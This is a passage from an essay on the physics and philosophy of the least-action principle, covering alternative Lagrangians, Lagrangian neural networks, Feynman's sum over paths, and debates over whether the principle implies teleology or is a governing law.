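Conversely, two Lagrangians can give the same free motion but different motions under a constraint. The Lagrangians ½(ẋ² + ẏ² + ż²) and ½(ẋ² + ẏ² + 2ż²) both describe a free particle that moves in a straight line at constant speed. Under the constraint, in the state just described, the first gives ÿ = −1 and the second gives ÿ = −4/3. The second Lagrangian in effect gives the particle twice as much inertia in the z direction, which affects its motion only when a force acts on it.

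A constraint can therefore decide between Lagrangians that work equally well for free motion. This supports the physicist who prefers one Lagrangian because it keeps working when the system changes, but the reason again comes from outside the original equations of motion. Prince and colleagues did not attempt a classification like Douglas's for constrained systems, which they expect would be very difficult.

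### Loosening the rules

Douglas's system has no Lagrangian in x and y that satisfies the Helmholtz conditions. It acquires one as soon as we relax what a Lagrangian may contain. Bateman's method, which gave the damped weight a mirror oscillator, multiplies each equation by a new variable. For Douglas's system, we take u(ẍ + ẏ) + w(ÿ + y) and integrate by parts to remove the accelerations:

L = −u̇ẋ + uẏ − ẇẏ + wy.

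Varying u and w gives back the two original equations. Varying x and y gives equations for the new variables, ü = 0 and ẅ + w = u̇.

The method works equally well for almost any equations, so we learn little about this system in particular from its success. The action is also a strange thing to economize, because before we integrate by parts it is a sum of terms that are each zero on every true motion. If u and w are zero throughout, which their equations allow, the action is zero for every path of x and y, whether or not that path is a true motion. Gitman and Kupriyanov add that anyone who uses this method has to explain what the new variables mean.

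Another way to relax the rules is to treat velocities as variables in their own right. Two second-order equations then become four first-order ones. For Douglas's system, with p for the velocity of x and q for the velocity of y, they are

ẋ = p, ẏ = q, ṗ = −q and q̇ = −y.

Hojman and colleagues report that Hojman and Urrutia solved the inverse problem for first-order equations in 1981, with a way to construct infinitely many Lagrangians for such systems. These Lagrangians contain the rates of change only to the first power. One that works here is

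L = (p + y)(ẋ − q̇) + qẏ − ½(p + y)² − ½(q² + y²).

Douglas's system becomes simpler with the new variable s = x − ẏ. Since s̈ = ẍ + ẏ = 0, s moves like a free particle, while y remains an ordinary oscillator. In terms of s and y, the system has the Lagrangian ½(ṡ² + ẏ² − y²). It has no Lagrangian only if we insist on treating x, rather than s, as a position.

After this change, we compare paths that have the same values of y and x − ẏ at the start and finish, instead of the same y and x, so if the system has a goal, that goal is no longer a position. Hojman and colleagues also note that when a system has only first-order Lagrangians, its position coordinates x and y could not both have definite values in the quantum theory built from them.

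Gitman and Kupriyanov's general construction shows why first-order Lagrangians are so easy to find. A motion's starting values do not change as it proceeds, and we can easily write an action that is stationary when a set of quantities stays constant. If we know the solutions, we can express the starting values in terms of the present state and the time. Substituting these expressions into that action gives an action for the original equations.

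This recipe works for any smooth first-order equations with an even number of variables, whatever forces they describe, so requiring an action in this loose sense rules out none of these equations. It resembles the version of Fermat's principle that Clerselier offered as a compromise, which could not be false because it ruled out no route. The Helmholtz conditions do rule out some motions, but only after someone has decided which variables count as positions.

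### Lagrangians fitted to recorded motion

Researchers now also approach the inverse problem with data in place of equations. In 2020, Miles Cranmer and colleagues introduced *Lagrangian neural networks*. Such a network takes positions and velocities as input and returns a single number, which serves as the Lagrangian. For one coordinate and no explicit dependence on time, the Euler–Lagrange equation gives the acceleration as

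ẍ = (∂L/∂x − ẋ ∂²L/∂x∂ẋ) / (∂²L/∂ẋ²).

The training program calculates this acceleration from the network, compares it with the recorded one, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Trivial changes to L do not affect this acceleration, so the recordings cannot determine them.

A program can instead try to make the Euler–Lagrange expression itself as close to zero as possible along the recorded motions. Like Offen's method, it has to exclude Lagrangians that are zero or only a total derivative.

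We can normalize a Lagrangian L by fixing its value and some of its derivatives at a single reference state. For a weight on a spring with mass and frequency both equal to 1, we might choose the moment when it passes the centre with speed 1. We could then require that, at that moment, L is ½, the momentum ∂L/∂ẋ is 1, and the multiplier ∂²L/∂ẋ² is 1. The last requirement sets the scale of L and excludes total derivatives, whose multiplier is zero.

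The usual Lagrangian, ½v² − ½x², meets all three requirements. So does

L = v⁴/12 + ½x²v² − ¼x⁴ + ⅔v − ¼.

Its Euler–Lagrange equation is (v² + x²)(ẍ + x) = 0, which has exactly the same solutions as ẍ = −x. The two Lagrangians agree at the reference state but not elsewhere:

| | Usual Lagrangian | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the reference state | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Momentum at the reference state | 1 | 1 |
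| Multiplier at the reference state | 1 | 1 |
| "Energy" of a swing of 1 metre | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Energy" of a swing of 2 metres | 2 | 4.25 |

No recording of the weight's motion, however long or precise, could favour one Lagrangian over the other. The alternative's multiplier, v² + x², is a constant of the motion, and normalizing it at one state does not stop it from taking other values on other swings. Requiring least action over short stretches would not help either, since both multipliers are positive for every swing. The Lagrangian the program returns depends on other things, such as the form of the network, its initial parameters and any preference for smooth functions, so an energy calculated from it partly reflects those choices.

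Recordings also tend to consist of positions at separate moments, without velocities or accelerations. Barbero-Liñán and colleagues describe a version of mechanics that suits such data. A *discrete Lagrangian* is a function of two successive positions, a and b, and the action is its sum over all successive pairs. If a camera photographs the weight every h seconds, then

½cos(ωh)(a² + b²) − ab

is a discrete Lagrangian for the photographs. It depends on the frequency only through cos(ωh). With one photograph per second, a weight that swings once in ten seconds therefore has the same discrete Lagrangian as one that swings nine times.

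An accurate fit does not even show that the recorded motion has a Lagrangian. With one coordinate, a Lagrangian always exists, so an accurate fit was always possible. With two, a network could come very close to fitting Douglas's system, even though no Lagrangian in x and y gives its equations exactly. It could do this by representing the variant in which x pushes back on y with strength ε. If ε is 0.001, the frequency of y changes by only 0.05 per cent, and after 30 swings the two versions of y are still less than a tenth of a radian out of step.

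## Whether the final state explains the path

Even if a motion has a Lagrangian and everyone agrees on which one to use, the action calculation for the thrown ball starts from the landing and works back to the launch. *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (2015) imagines Hamilton asking for an apple's initial and final events before naming the path between them. The final event can therefore seem to explain the path. Butterfield describes this as the idea that the values the action would reach at the end of the possible paths somehow determine, from the start, which path the body takes.

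### The same law, one step at a time

Butterfield's reply is mathematical rather than a general objection to final causes. The principle and the Euler–Lagrange equations imply each other, and the equations determine the rest of the motion from the initial positions and velocities alone. We can therefore say that the initial state and the equations cause the path, without mentioning where it ends.

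*A special lecture* explains why a law about whole paths contains a law about single moments. If changing one small piece of a path could lower the action of that piece, the same change would lower the action of the whole. Every piece of a least-action path must therefore have the least action between its own ends, and the same reasoning works for stationary action. Over a very short piece the body hardly moves, so only the slope of the potential energy matters, and that slope gives the force.

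We can see this in the ball's flight by replacing it with straight segments that each last h seconds. Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be three successive heights. If we hold y₁ and y₃ fixed and vary y₂, the action is stationary when

y₁ + y₃ = 2y₂ − 10h².

With half-second steps, the last term is 2.5. From heights of 0 and 3.75 metres, the equation gives 5 metres next, then 3.75, then 0. From the last two heights, it gives the earlier ones in reverse order, and it also gives any height from the two on either side. Nothing in the equation marks one of these uses as the explanation and the others as mere calculation.

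Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam, whom Glick quotes, expected physical laws in general to have both a step-by-step form and a whole-path form. They held that the choice between them "depends on convenience alone" and dismissed metaphysical speculation about the action principle as "scientifically unintelligible". Lagrange had been milder, calling the principle a simple result of the laws of mechanics.

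But equivalence is symmetric, so deriving one of two equivalent statements from the other does not show which explains which. Butterfield offers his argument as a strong reason to reject final causes, yet he concludes only that the efficient-cause interpretation is "surely just as good". This shows that one can accept mechanics without accepting final causes, but not that final causes are wrong. And if the choice really is a matter of convenience, the equations give no reason to prefer efficient causes either.

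The final state determines the motion just as the initial state does, so determination alone doesn't settle which of them explains it. A ball that reaches the ground at t = 2 moving downwards at 10 m/s must have left it at t = 0 moving upwards at 10 m/s. Most of us still regard the launch as the cause, because we believe that causes come before their effects. That belief is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the equations.

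### A premise, not a target

Glick's objection to final causes does not depend on equivalence. In a familiar teleological explanation, someone acts to reach a goal, such as drinking water to stop being thirsty. In a least-action explanation, we assume both the starting point and the endpoint and explain the path between them. For example, Fermat's principle explains why light that goes from a lamp to a point under water bends where it does, but this does not imply that the light was trying to reach that point. The lamp sends light in many directions, and the principle applies to each ray wherever it ends up.

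The ball's landing is no more special than any other endpoint. If we require the ball to be Y metres up after two seconds, it must leave the ground at 10 + Y/2 metres per second, whatever Y is. We could also end the calculation after one second, when the ball is 5 metres up, and get the same launch speed of 10 metres per second as we get from the landing. The physicist chooses the endpoint. Similarly, a detective can work out from a bullet hole which way a gun was pointing, even if the gun went off by accident.

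Glick considers the reply that each point along the path is an intermediate goal, the best place to be on the way to the endpoint. He answers that these points are best only in relation to the endpoint, so they are good only if the endpoint is.

One could instead take the goal to be stationary action itself. Glick is open to calling this teleology in a broad sense, though he sees no obvious way in which a stationary path is the best one. But stationary action is a property of the body's whole history, not a state the body has yet to reach, so on this view the endpoint doesn't explain the path.

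### An unreachable endpoint

We can test Glick's point with a weight on a spring, because after exactly half a swing the weight is back at the midpoint however fast it started. Suppose a 1 kg weight is at the midpoint at t = 0 and takes one second to complete half a swing, so that ω is π. If it starts with velocity v, its position at time t is (v/ω) sin ωt. To be 1 metre to the right of the midpoint at time T, it must therefore start with velocity ω/sin ωT.

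| Time T (s) | Starting velocity needed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.14 |
| 0.9 | 10.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 | none |
| 1.01 | −100 |
| 1.1 | −10.2 |

As T approaches one second from below, the weight needs an ever larger starting velocity to the right to reach its final position at time T. If T is just over one second, it needs an equally large velocity to the left. When T is exactly one second, which is π/ω, no starting velocity gets it to that position in time.

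Calculating the action confirms this. If we add the half-wave a sin πt, where a is its size in metres, to any path that runs from the midpoint to the 1-metre mark in one second, the action changes by exactly −πa. This change is proportional to a, so the action is not flat for any of these paths.

These results make sense if the endpoints are premises. This weight cannot be at the midpoint now and 1 metre away in one second, so those two premises contradict each other. It can be at the midpoint both now and in one second, but those premises don't contain enough information to single out a path.

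These cases are harder to explain if the endpoint is a target. People who aim at something they can't reach still do something in the attempt, whereas the principle gives no motion at all for the weight that should be 1 metre away. And if a weight swings out 10 centimetres and returns to the midpoint, its starting velocity of 0.31 m/s explains why it swung 10 centimetres and not 20, but its return does not.

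Endpoints also regularly fail to determine a single path for the fourth-power oscillator, so this spring is not an exception. For both oscillators, the starting position and velocity determine a single motion. A position and velocity at one time are therefore a better basis for explaining the motion than two positions at different times, but this does not show whether that time should be the first moment or the last.

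### Gondran's two actions

Henri Poincaré complained that, in the usual statement of the principle, a particle "seems to know the point to which we want to take it". Gondran and Gondran attribute this puzzle to confusing two actions that use the same Lagrangian integral, and so are not Maupertuis's and Hamilton's.

They call one the *Euler–Lagrange action*. It depends on where the body starts, where it ends and how long it takes, so we can't calculate it until we know the endpoint. They see this action as a way to answer a question only an observer would ask, which is what starting velocity would have brought the body to its current position in that time. For the ball, that velocity is 10 m/s.

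The other, the *Hamilton–Jacobi action*, is a function S(y, t) with a value at every height and time. Its slope with respect to height, divided by the mass, gives the velocity of a body at that height. If we know S everywhere at the start, the equation

∂S/∂t + (∂S/∂y)²/2m + V = 0

determines how it changes from moment to moment. For the ball, we can start with S = 10y, which gives a velocity of 10 m/s at every height. The equation then gives a velocity of 10 − 10t at time t. A ball that starts on the ground and follows these velocities lands after two seconds, and we never had to use the landing in the calculation.

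The Hamilton–Jacobi action S also involves a minimum, taken over possible pasts. To find S at a given place and time, we add the initial value of S at each possible starting point to the Euler–Lagrange action from that point, then choose the smallest total. Gondran and Gondran conclude that the Hamilton–Jacobi action "seems to be the action used by Nature", while the Euler–Lagrange action belongs to the observer.

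They are right that these are different problems, and confusing them does make the ball's final position seem to explain its path. The claim about nature is less convincing. A single ball has one starting velocity, but S assigns a velocity to every height. The starting functions 10y and 10y + y² have the same slope at the ground, so they give our ball the same flight, but they give different velocities at every other height. We therefore can't tell from the flight which function nature used.

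The function S can also break down while the motion continues normally. Suppose many identical weights on identical springs start from different places with the same velocity. If ω = π, they all reach the same position after half a second, but with different velocities. S can't have a slope there that matches all those velocities, but each weight keeps swinging. The ordinary equation of motion also works forwards from the start, without such a function.

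### Adding up the paths

Quantum mechanics offers a different kind of answer by explaining why the action is stationary. In *Space-Time Approach to Non-Relativistic Quantum Mechanics*, Feynman (1948) gave every path between two points a contribution of the same size, including paths that violate Newton's laws. We can picture each contribution as an arrow of fixed length turned through an angle of S/ħ, where S is the path's action and ħ is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. To find how likely a particle is to arrive at a certain place, we join the arrows end to end for all the paths that lead there, then square the distance from the first tail to the last tip.

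Because ħ is so small, a slight change in the action can turn an arrow many times. For the 1 kg ball that lands after two seconds, changing the height of a path that rises to 4 metres by only 2.5 × 10⁻³⁴ metres turns the arrow through a full circle. The arrows of paths near this one therefore point in every direction and cancel out.

Near the true path, which rises to 5 metres, the action barely changes with height. The arrows stay within half a turn of the true path's arrow for heights up to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres above or below it. This range is far too small to measure, but it is about 10¹⁷ times wider than the distance that produced a full turn near 4 metres. Paths within this range reinforce each other and contribute almost all of the sum. For an electron making the same flight under gravity alone, the range would extend about 1.7 centimetres either way, because the action is proportional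 to mass. As ħ shrinks towards zero, only the path of stationary action remains, which gives Hamilton's principle.

The path integral explains why the true path can be a saddle point of the action as well as a minimum, which a tendency to minimize action cannot. Neighboring paths have nearly the same phase wherever the action is stationary, so their contributions reinforce each other in both cases.

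It also gives the other paths a physical role. In Newton's mechanics, putting a board across a route that the ball doesn't take has no effect on the ball. But *A special lecture* describes how blocking the paths near a ray of light makes the light spread out, which is called diffraction, and adds that the same happens with particles of matter. Feynman said the particle "smells" the neighbouring paths, which makes the calculation sound more purposeful than it is.

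### Does the sum remove the purpose?

Yemima Ben-Menahem argued in *Causation in Science* (2018) that this explanation "completely defeats the teleological interpretation" of least action. Michael Stöltzner had written in 1994 that the idea of a goal-directed particle "breaks down" once we consider the sum over paths. Glick, who quotes both, thinks almost every step of the argument is mistaken.

He objects that agreement between two theories in a limit does not show which one explains the other. Least action already fitted the motion of everyday bodies, so quantum mechanics had to agree with it there or be wrong. And since ħ is not zero, least action is strictly false if quantum mechanics is true, so it is odd to say that quantum mechanics supports it.

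This seems Glick's weakest objection, because we can use Feynman's arrows to derive the principle and estimate where it will fail, as with the electron, but we can't recover the arrows from the principle alone. Glick replies that least action is more general in another respect, since it applies to any possible law of motion, while the sum over paths belongs to a theory with a particular law. But Feynman's method also leaves the potential energy open, and many equations of motion have no Lagrangian, so the difference in generality is smaller than Glick suggests.

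Glick's next objection is stronger. Even if least action follows from something deeper, it may still be explanatory. Few philosophers believe only in what is fundamental, and a derived principle can reveal real dependence in nature. If that dependence looks teleological, he argues, deriving the principle does not remove the teleology.

Sometimes, though, a derivation changes how we should read the principle. People once said that suction pumps work because nature abhors a vacuum. Air pressure explains how the pumps work and why they cannot raise water more than about 10 metres. We can still rely on the rule that water follows the piston up to that height, but we don't need nature to abhor a vacuum to explain it. Whether we can drop purpose from least action in the same way depends on what we can conclude about the world from the sum over paths.

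Glick points out that the sum is not a causal mechanism like air pressure. Ripples on a pond interfere in ordinary space, but Feynman's paths run through the space of possible configurations, which has six dimensions for just two particles. Unless that space is physically real, talk of paths interfering is only a metaphor. According to Glick, Feynman seems to have treated the paths as a tool for making predictions. The sum therefore gives us no mechanism to replace the purpose.

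That is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to have found a mechanism, but Ben-Menahem's conclusion that the endpoint is not a goal requires only an explanation of the motion that doesn't treat it as one. Glick does not claim that the sum over paths is teleological. Feynman's theory uses the same rule to give a probability of arrival for every place the particle might reach, so the endpoint is not a fixed premise.

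Feynman's 1948 paper also shows how to separate the past from the future. At any chosen moment, we can combine the contributions from the earlier parts of all the paths into a *wave function*, which does not depend on anything that happens afterwards. Adding one short step to the paths gives the wave function at the next moment, and in the limit of very short steps this becomes Schrödinger's equation, the step-by-step law of quantum mechanics. But Feynman combined the later parts of the paths in the same way, into a second function that represents the experiment still to come and obeys the same law with time reversed. The sum over paths explains why the action is stationary, but like the equation for the ball's three heights, it can be applied forward from the initial state or backward from the final one.

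Even this separation depends on the kind of action. It works because the Lagrangian contains only positions and velocities at a single time, so the action of a path is the sum of the actions of its parts. Feynman considered forces that take time to act, for which the action may contain the product of a position now and a position some time later. We can't divide such an action into earlier and later parts, and Feynman noted that no wave function then describes the system's state at a given moment. We therefore can't use a present state to explain what happens next, although we can still define the probability of getting from one region to another.

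## What kind of law least action could be

Even if the endpoint of a path is not a goal, the least-action principle may be more than a simple result of the laws of mechanics, as Lagrange took it to be. Several philosophers and physicists have treated it as a principle in its own right. Some of their proposals require only that a motion have at least one action, while others require that one particular action be the real one.

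### A constraint on the laws of motion

We can explain why every design for a perpetual-motion machine fails in two ways. One is to find the friction or the missing force in each design. The other is to point out that energy is conserved, which rules out all the designs at once without tracing any causes. In a 2016 book, Marc Lange calls the second an explanation by constraint. It works only if conservation of energy limits what the laws of motion could have been. If each force merely happens to conserve energy, the conservation law is a coincidence and can't explain why all forces conserve energy. Lange's test is resilience, meaning whether the generalization would still have held under different laws of motion.

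Lange wrote that people have more often regarded least action as a coincidence than as a constraint. Glick argues that it passes the test for a constraint about as well as conservation of energy does. The principle holds for many different forces, and Feynman extended it from Newton's second law to the relativistic version, which would be puzzling if it were a coincidence. Glick says the principle limits how a system can get from one state to another, just as conservation laws limit its whole history, and physicists do not usually see purpose in conservation laws.

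Max Planck had already appealed to relativity in a passage from 1934 that Glick quotes. He wrote that Einstein's theory had shown that many theorems were not universal, but that least action "occupies the highest position among physical laws". His reason was that all observers in uniform motion agree on the value of the action.

For example, suppose a particle moves at 0.6 times the speed of light for 5 seconds by the laboratory's clocks. A clock travelling with it measures 4 seconds. With the Lagrangian −m₀c²√(1 − v²/c²), an observer in the laboratory calculates an action of −m₀c² × 0.8 × 5. An observer travelling with the particle, for whom it is at rest, calculates −m₀c² × 1 × 4, which is the same. But the integral of ½m₀v² is 0.9m₀c² for the laboratory observer and zero for the travelling observer.

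So relativity replaced the Newtonian action but kept the general scheme, that some action is stationary. Glick notes that Planck distinguished this scheme from its particular versions. The scheme requires only some action, but Planck's reason for ranking it so highly applies only to certain actions. Any suitable function of velocity is a Lagrangian for a free particle, but only constant multiples of √(1 − v²/c²) give an action on which all these observers agree.

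The main difficulty for Glick and Planck is saying what would count as the principle failing. If velocities may count as separate variables, Gitman and Kupriyanov's recipe gives almost any equations of motion an action. The principle would then hold under almost any change in the laws, but it would hardly constrain them. If the coordinates must be positions, the principle does rule out some laws, such as Douglas's pair of equations. But its resilience is then in doubt, because a slight change to a law can leave that law without a Lagrangian. Calling the principle a constraint in this stricter sense means claiming that laws like Douglas's are impossible, but its success so far shows only that physicists have not needed such laws.

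A further problem is that least action is not strictly true in quantum mechanics. Glick restricts his claim to classical physics, where he thinks the principle is "robust", and admits that resilience is hard to define precisely. Lange leaves it to science to decide between constraint and coincidence, and Glick finds prominent physicists on both sides.

### Objects and their powers

According to dispositional essentialism, at least some basic properties are powers by nature. Things with negative charge repel one another, and this is part of what negative charge is. A property that worked differently would not be charge, and Smart and Thébault (2015) call such a property "schmarge" in *On the Metaphysics of Least Action*. On this view, the laws follow from what the properties are, so no law has to make charged bodies repel each other.

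Katzav (2004), in *Dispositions and the Principle of Least Action*, argued that the principle is incompatible with a world made up only of objects and their powers. His first argument is that comparing actions presupposes that the same objects, with the same intrinsic properties and starting arrangement, could have moved differently, which a dispositional essentialist has to deny. His second is that the principle should explain why things have their dispositions. If the dispositions did all the explaining, it would look like a coincidence that the action is stationary on every actual path, and he argued that this regularity is too orderly to be an accident.

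Ellis (2005), in *Katzav on the limitations of dispositionalism*, replied that a thing's behavior also depends on its kind, and that the most general kind is the physical system. On this view, obeying the principle is part of the essence of that kind, so every physical system is disposed to obey it. Katzav answered in *Ellis on the limitations of dispositionalism* that this gets the principle wrong, because the principle presupposes that an object could have had other dispositions, and so the object's essence cannot be enough to explain the ones it has.

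Smart and Thébault side with the dispositionalists, but in their shorter paper, *Dispositions and the principle of least action revisited* (2015), they reject Katzav's objections for different reasons from Ellis's. They answer his first argument with Alexander Bird's reply that the principle requires only that the other paths be logically possible. We can describe these paths without contradiction, even if no object with these powers could follow them.

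The thrown ball supports Bird. On the path that rises to 4 metres, the ball slows by 8 m/s every second instead of 10. A 1 kg ball would do this if a steady upward force of 2 newtons acted on it, and its mass would still behave as mass always does. We can calculate this path's action, −32, from the formula for the path alone, without assuming any push.

Katzav's second argument is harder to answer. Smart and Thébault reply that if the powers of things necessitate a stationary action, it is no accident. But a Lagrangian requires the powers to fit together, and the idea of a power doesn't seem to exclude equations like Douglas's. So we can still ask why the actual powers fit together. Ellis says that their fitting together is part of the essence of a physical system, but this restates the fact without explaining it. Smart and Thébault think that asking why the principle holds amounts to asking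 why mass exists, and they don't think a dispositionalist has to answer that. Their position is consistent, but it leaves unexplained what Katzav wanted the principle to explain.

Both replies require only that some action or other be stationary. On both, the powers produce the behavior and the principle describes it. But on Katzav's own view, things have their dispositions because a certain quantity is stationary, so there has to be a fact about which quantity it is.

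### Laws that govern and laws that summarize

Katzav's view fits better with David Armstrong's account of laws, on which a law is a relation between properties that makes one accompany the other. Smart and Thébault suggest that the law of least action would then be that being a physical system necessitates having a stationary action. This creates a problem, because Newton's law of gravity would also be a law of this kind, and two separate laws would each be enough to make an apple fall.

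Smart and Thébault consider several ways to avoid this duplication. They argue that gravity cannot be a special case of least action, because gravity concerns single moments and least action concerns whole paths. They also argue that the two cannot be one law under two descriptions, because the principle with the full Lagrangian also yields electromagnetism, which does not follow from gravity. They conclude that a follower of Armstrong must either accept the duplication or deny that one of the two is a law, and they would deny that the equations of motion are laws. The follower then needs one privileged action, because a governing law has to govern some definite quantity.

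Followers of David Hume hold that laws do not make anything happen. In David Lewis's version, the laws are the generalizations in the best summary of everything that happens, meaning the one that best combines simplicity and information. Smart and Thébault argue that least action suits this account very well, since a single principle covers every kind of motion. The summary starts from this principle, and the equations of motion still count as laws because they follow from it. Katzav's first argument is not a problem for this view, because on this view nothing forces a body to take the path it takes.

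Smart and Thébault argue that a summary can also explain. If 52 per cent of people in an exit poll voted for Barack Obama, the best explanation is that about 52 per cent of all voters did. In the same way, a wide regularity can explain a narrower one. Critics object that neither regularity explains why anything happens. Smart and Thébault answer that we should judge Humeans by Humean standards, which don't require a further reason behind the regularities.

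The case for ranking the principle above other laws is a little weaker than they suggest. The principle doesn't determine any motion until we specify a Lagrangian, and for the thrown ball, "the action of ½v² − 10y is stationary" is no simpler than dv/dt = −10. The principle does simplify the description of larger systems. For two bodies that attract each other in space, one Lagrangian replaces six equations of motion.

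This account requires only that some action exist, so its followers can choose whichever Lagrangian makes the summary shortest without having to think that nature prefers it.

### The paths not taken

It is odd, however, for a summary of what happens to mention so many motions that don't happen. Butterfield (2003) examines this oddity in *Some Aspects of Modality in Analytical Mechanics*. Physicists often consider a system with a different starting state or under different forces, and such motions still obey the laws. Hamilton's principle goes further, because it compares the actual motion with motions that break the law under the same forces. This seems to conflict with the plausible idea that only facts about the actual world can make a statement about it true.

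Butterfield takes his answer from Lewis. The sentence "He is slimmer than he would have been without the diet" mentions a man who doesn't exist, but the actual man's characteristics determine which imagined man is relevant and how the two compare. Butterfield also imagines telling a friend that Buenos Aires is like a Spanish-speaking Sydney, which brings in a second city only as a quick way to describe the first.

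He then shows that Hamilton's principle is an infinite list of such "would have" statements. For the family of paths in the ball example, one such statement is that if the ball had peaked less than 7.5 millimetres above 5 metres, the action would have changed by less than 0.01 for each metre of extra height. A stricter limit than 0.01 requires a smaller range of heights, but under the principle every limit, however strict, has a suitable range. The actual flight determines which paths are close to it and how their actions compare with its own, so the other paths don't have to be real.

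Anyone still uneasy about the paths a body does not take can use the Euler–Lagrange equations, which involve only the path it does take. These equations are equivalent to the principle for ordinary systems, but not for systems with constraints like that of the rolling disk. Butterfield concedes that for such systems one could treat the principle as a useful instrument rather than a truth. His defence works for any action, because each Lagrangian for a motion produces its own list of true statements.

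In *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action*, Vladislav Terekhovich gives the other paths a larger role by proposing that they have a kind of being without actually existing. He draws on Leibniz's idea that all possible things strive for existence and that those with the most "essence" achieve it. Terekhovich holds that a body moves along all its possible paths at once in a "possible realm", and that only the path resulting from their combination exists in the actual one. He takes the action to measure a path's essence, and the path with the least action normally has the most essence. He models this account on Feynman's sum over paths.

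The proposal is attractive because it doesn't require the ball to know where it will land, since the ball tries every path. But the idea that less action means more essence fails for a weight on a spring. Over long enough times, the action of the other paths has no lower limit, so their essence should have no upper limit. Terekhovich recognizes that the action is sometimes a maximum or merely stationary, and so treats it as just one measure of essence, not its definition. We can then tell how much essence a path has only by seeing which path the body takes. The comparison with Feynman doesn't provide another measure, because his paths all make contributions of the same size.

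This proposal needs one privileged action, because different Lagrangians can rank the same paths differently, and how close a path comes to existing can't depend on which Lagrangian a physicist chooses.

### The form of an optimum without the aim

A hanging chain takes the shape that puts its centre of gravity as low as possible. We can calculate the shape from this fact without supposing that the chain has a purpose. *Formal teleology* treats least action similarly. It keeps the mathematical form of an optimum, in which we compare candidates by a single number and select one, but drops the idea that anything aims at the result. Michael Stöltzner and Paul Weingartner used the term in the title of a collection they edited in 2005, *Formal Teleology and Causality in Physics*. In an earlier paper that Smart and Thébault quote, Stöltzner wrote that the equations of motion deal with the local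 side of the dynamics, while the action principle "expresses a level of higher structure". He later described this structure as a systematic relation between the actual motion and the possible ones.

The view's strength is that it takes the whole-path form of the principle seriously without attributing foresight to a ball. It also applies to any action, because all actions have this form. But the comparison with the chain holds only when the action is actually least. At a saddle point, the selected path is not the best of the candidates by any ranking of their actions, so it lacks even the form of an optimum. Glick suggests that least action may help develop an account of formal teleology. But if that account must also cover saddle points, calling the principle teleological no longer contradicts anything Lagrange believed.

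### Whole histories as the basic facts

The physicist Ken Wharton takes the whole-path form more literally. *Exploring the Lagrangian Schema in Meeting Expectations as an Alternative* (Maghsoudi and Taheri Khorramabadi, 2023) describes the two pictures of physics he contrasts. In the "Newtonian schema", the universe works like a computer that receives an initial state and calculates the later ones in order. In his "Lagrangian schema", we fix some facts at both the beginning and the end, and a rule about the whole history determines everything else at once.

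Wharton argues that people believe in the computer picture because it matches how they solve physics problems. He considers this as poor a reason as the one people once had for placing the Earth at the centre of the universe. He thinks the best evidence for his alternative comes from quantum physics. Maghsoudi and Taheri Khorramabadi add that the computer picture is hard to apply to a universe with no first moment, or one where time runs in a loop.

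Wharton argues that the two pictures are not equivalent, even though they lead to the same equations, because they take different inputs. With Snell's law, we start from the angle at which the light meets the water and work out where it goes. With Fermat's principle, we start from both ends of the route and work out the path between them, including that angle.

That is a difference between two calculations, but it doesn't show which of them resembles nature. Fixing both ends is also a way people solve problems, so Wharton's warning applies to his own schema too. In his schema, unlike the Newtonian one, the facts we fix at the two ends can contradict each other, as they did for the weight on a spring with an unreachable endpoint.

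Wharton's picture may not need an action, because "Newton's second law holds at every moment" is also a condition on a whole history and allows the same histories. An action is essential only if it explains why one history occurs and the others don't. Wharton does write that systems behave as they do because it is "globally more efficient", but this explanation would need one privileged action to measure efficiency. The true path would also need to have the least value of that action, and for a weight on a spring it often does not.

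## What non-uniqueness does to the claim of purpose

Katzav, Terekhovich and Wharton all need one action to be the real one. But for many motions, several actions fit equally well, which is an argument against finding purpose in any of them.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. If a system aims at making a quantity stationary, some fact settles which quantity it is.
2. Alternative Lagrangians give the same motions.
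3. Nothing in those motions favours one of these Lagrangians over the others.
4. So the motions do not reveal an aim.

Ordinary aims can be hard to identify too. If a courier's quickest route has always been the cheapest in fuel, we can't tell from her routes whether she wants to save time or money. But we could ask her, or wait until roadworks mean the quickest route is no longer the cheapest. We can't ask a ball, and waiting doesn't help either, because alternative Lagrangians give the same motion from every starting point.

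Someone could reject the first premise by saying that a body aims to make all its actions stationary at once. For a body with no forces on it, steady motion gives the least integral of v² and the greatest integral of ln v, so this aim would have nothing to do with thrift. It would also add nothing to the equation of motion, which already determines every Lagrangian that fits it. A body with this aim would just move as the equation requires, and Clerselier had already conceded that much.

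The second premise holds only for some systems. Every system with one coordinate has alternative Lagrangians, but Do and Prince's pair of equations, ẍ = ty and ÿ = x, has only one action, so the argument doesn't apply to it. That action doesn't support the claim that nature is thrifty either, because the true path is always a saddle point rather than a minimum.

Non-uniqueness alone doesn't rule out purpose, because we can sometimes tell that people have an aim without knowing what it is. A believer in purpose could similarly treat the existence of some stationary quantity as a sign of an aim, even if we can't identify the quantity. But with one coordinate, such a quantity exists whatever the forces are, even for a boat slowed by friction. It would exist whether or not the system had an aim, so it isn't evidence of one. With more coordinates, some motions have no action, so finding one does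 tell us something, though not much.

### Does the action have physical significance?

In *Philosophical perspectives on the principle of least action*, Mohamed Akram (2024) uses alternative Lagrangians to argue against philosophers who give the action physical significance. Akram also rejects the view that the principle is a meta-law, a law that governs other laws, and argues that it applies so widely because second-order equations, which determine accelerations, are common among the fundamental laws of physics.

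This explanation is enough for systems with one coordinate, but not for systems with more. Douglas's two equations are second-order but have no Lagrangian in x and y, while the Dirac equation for the electron is first-order and has an action. So something else, such as forces that have a potential energy, must be part of why the principle applies so widely. A defender of meta-laws will then ask why the forces have that structure, which the prevalence of second-order equations does not explain.

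Carcassi and Aidala (2023), in *Geometric and physical interpretation of the action principle*, reach a similar view of the action through geometry. For a system with one coordinate, they use a space whose three axes are position, momentum and time. Each possible history is a curve in this space, and together the curves fill it like the streamlines of a fluid. They assume that states are neither created nor destroyed, so the flow is incompressible.

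Any path and a neighbouring path with the same ends form the edges of a thin strip. Carcassi and Aidala show that the difference between their actions equals the amount of fluid that crosses the strip, apart from a sign. If the path is a true history, the fluid flows along it and, to first order, none crosses the strip, so the action is stationary. For any other path, fluid crosses the strip for at least some neighbours. This explains the principle without any quantity being used up or economized.

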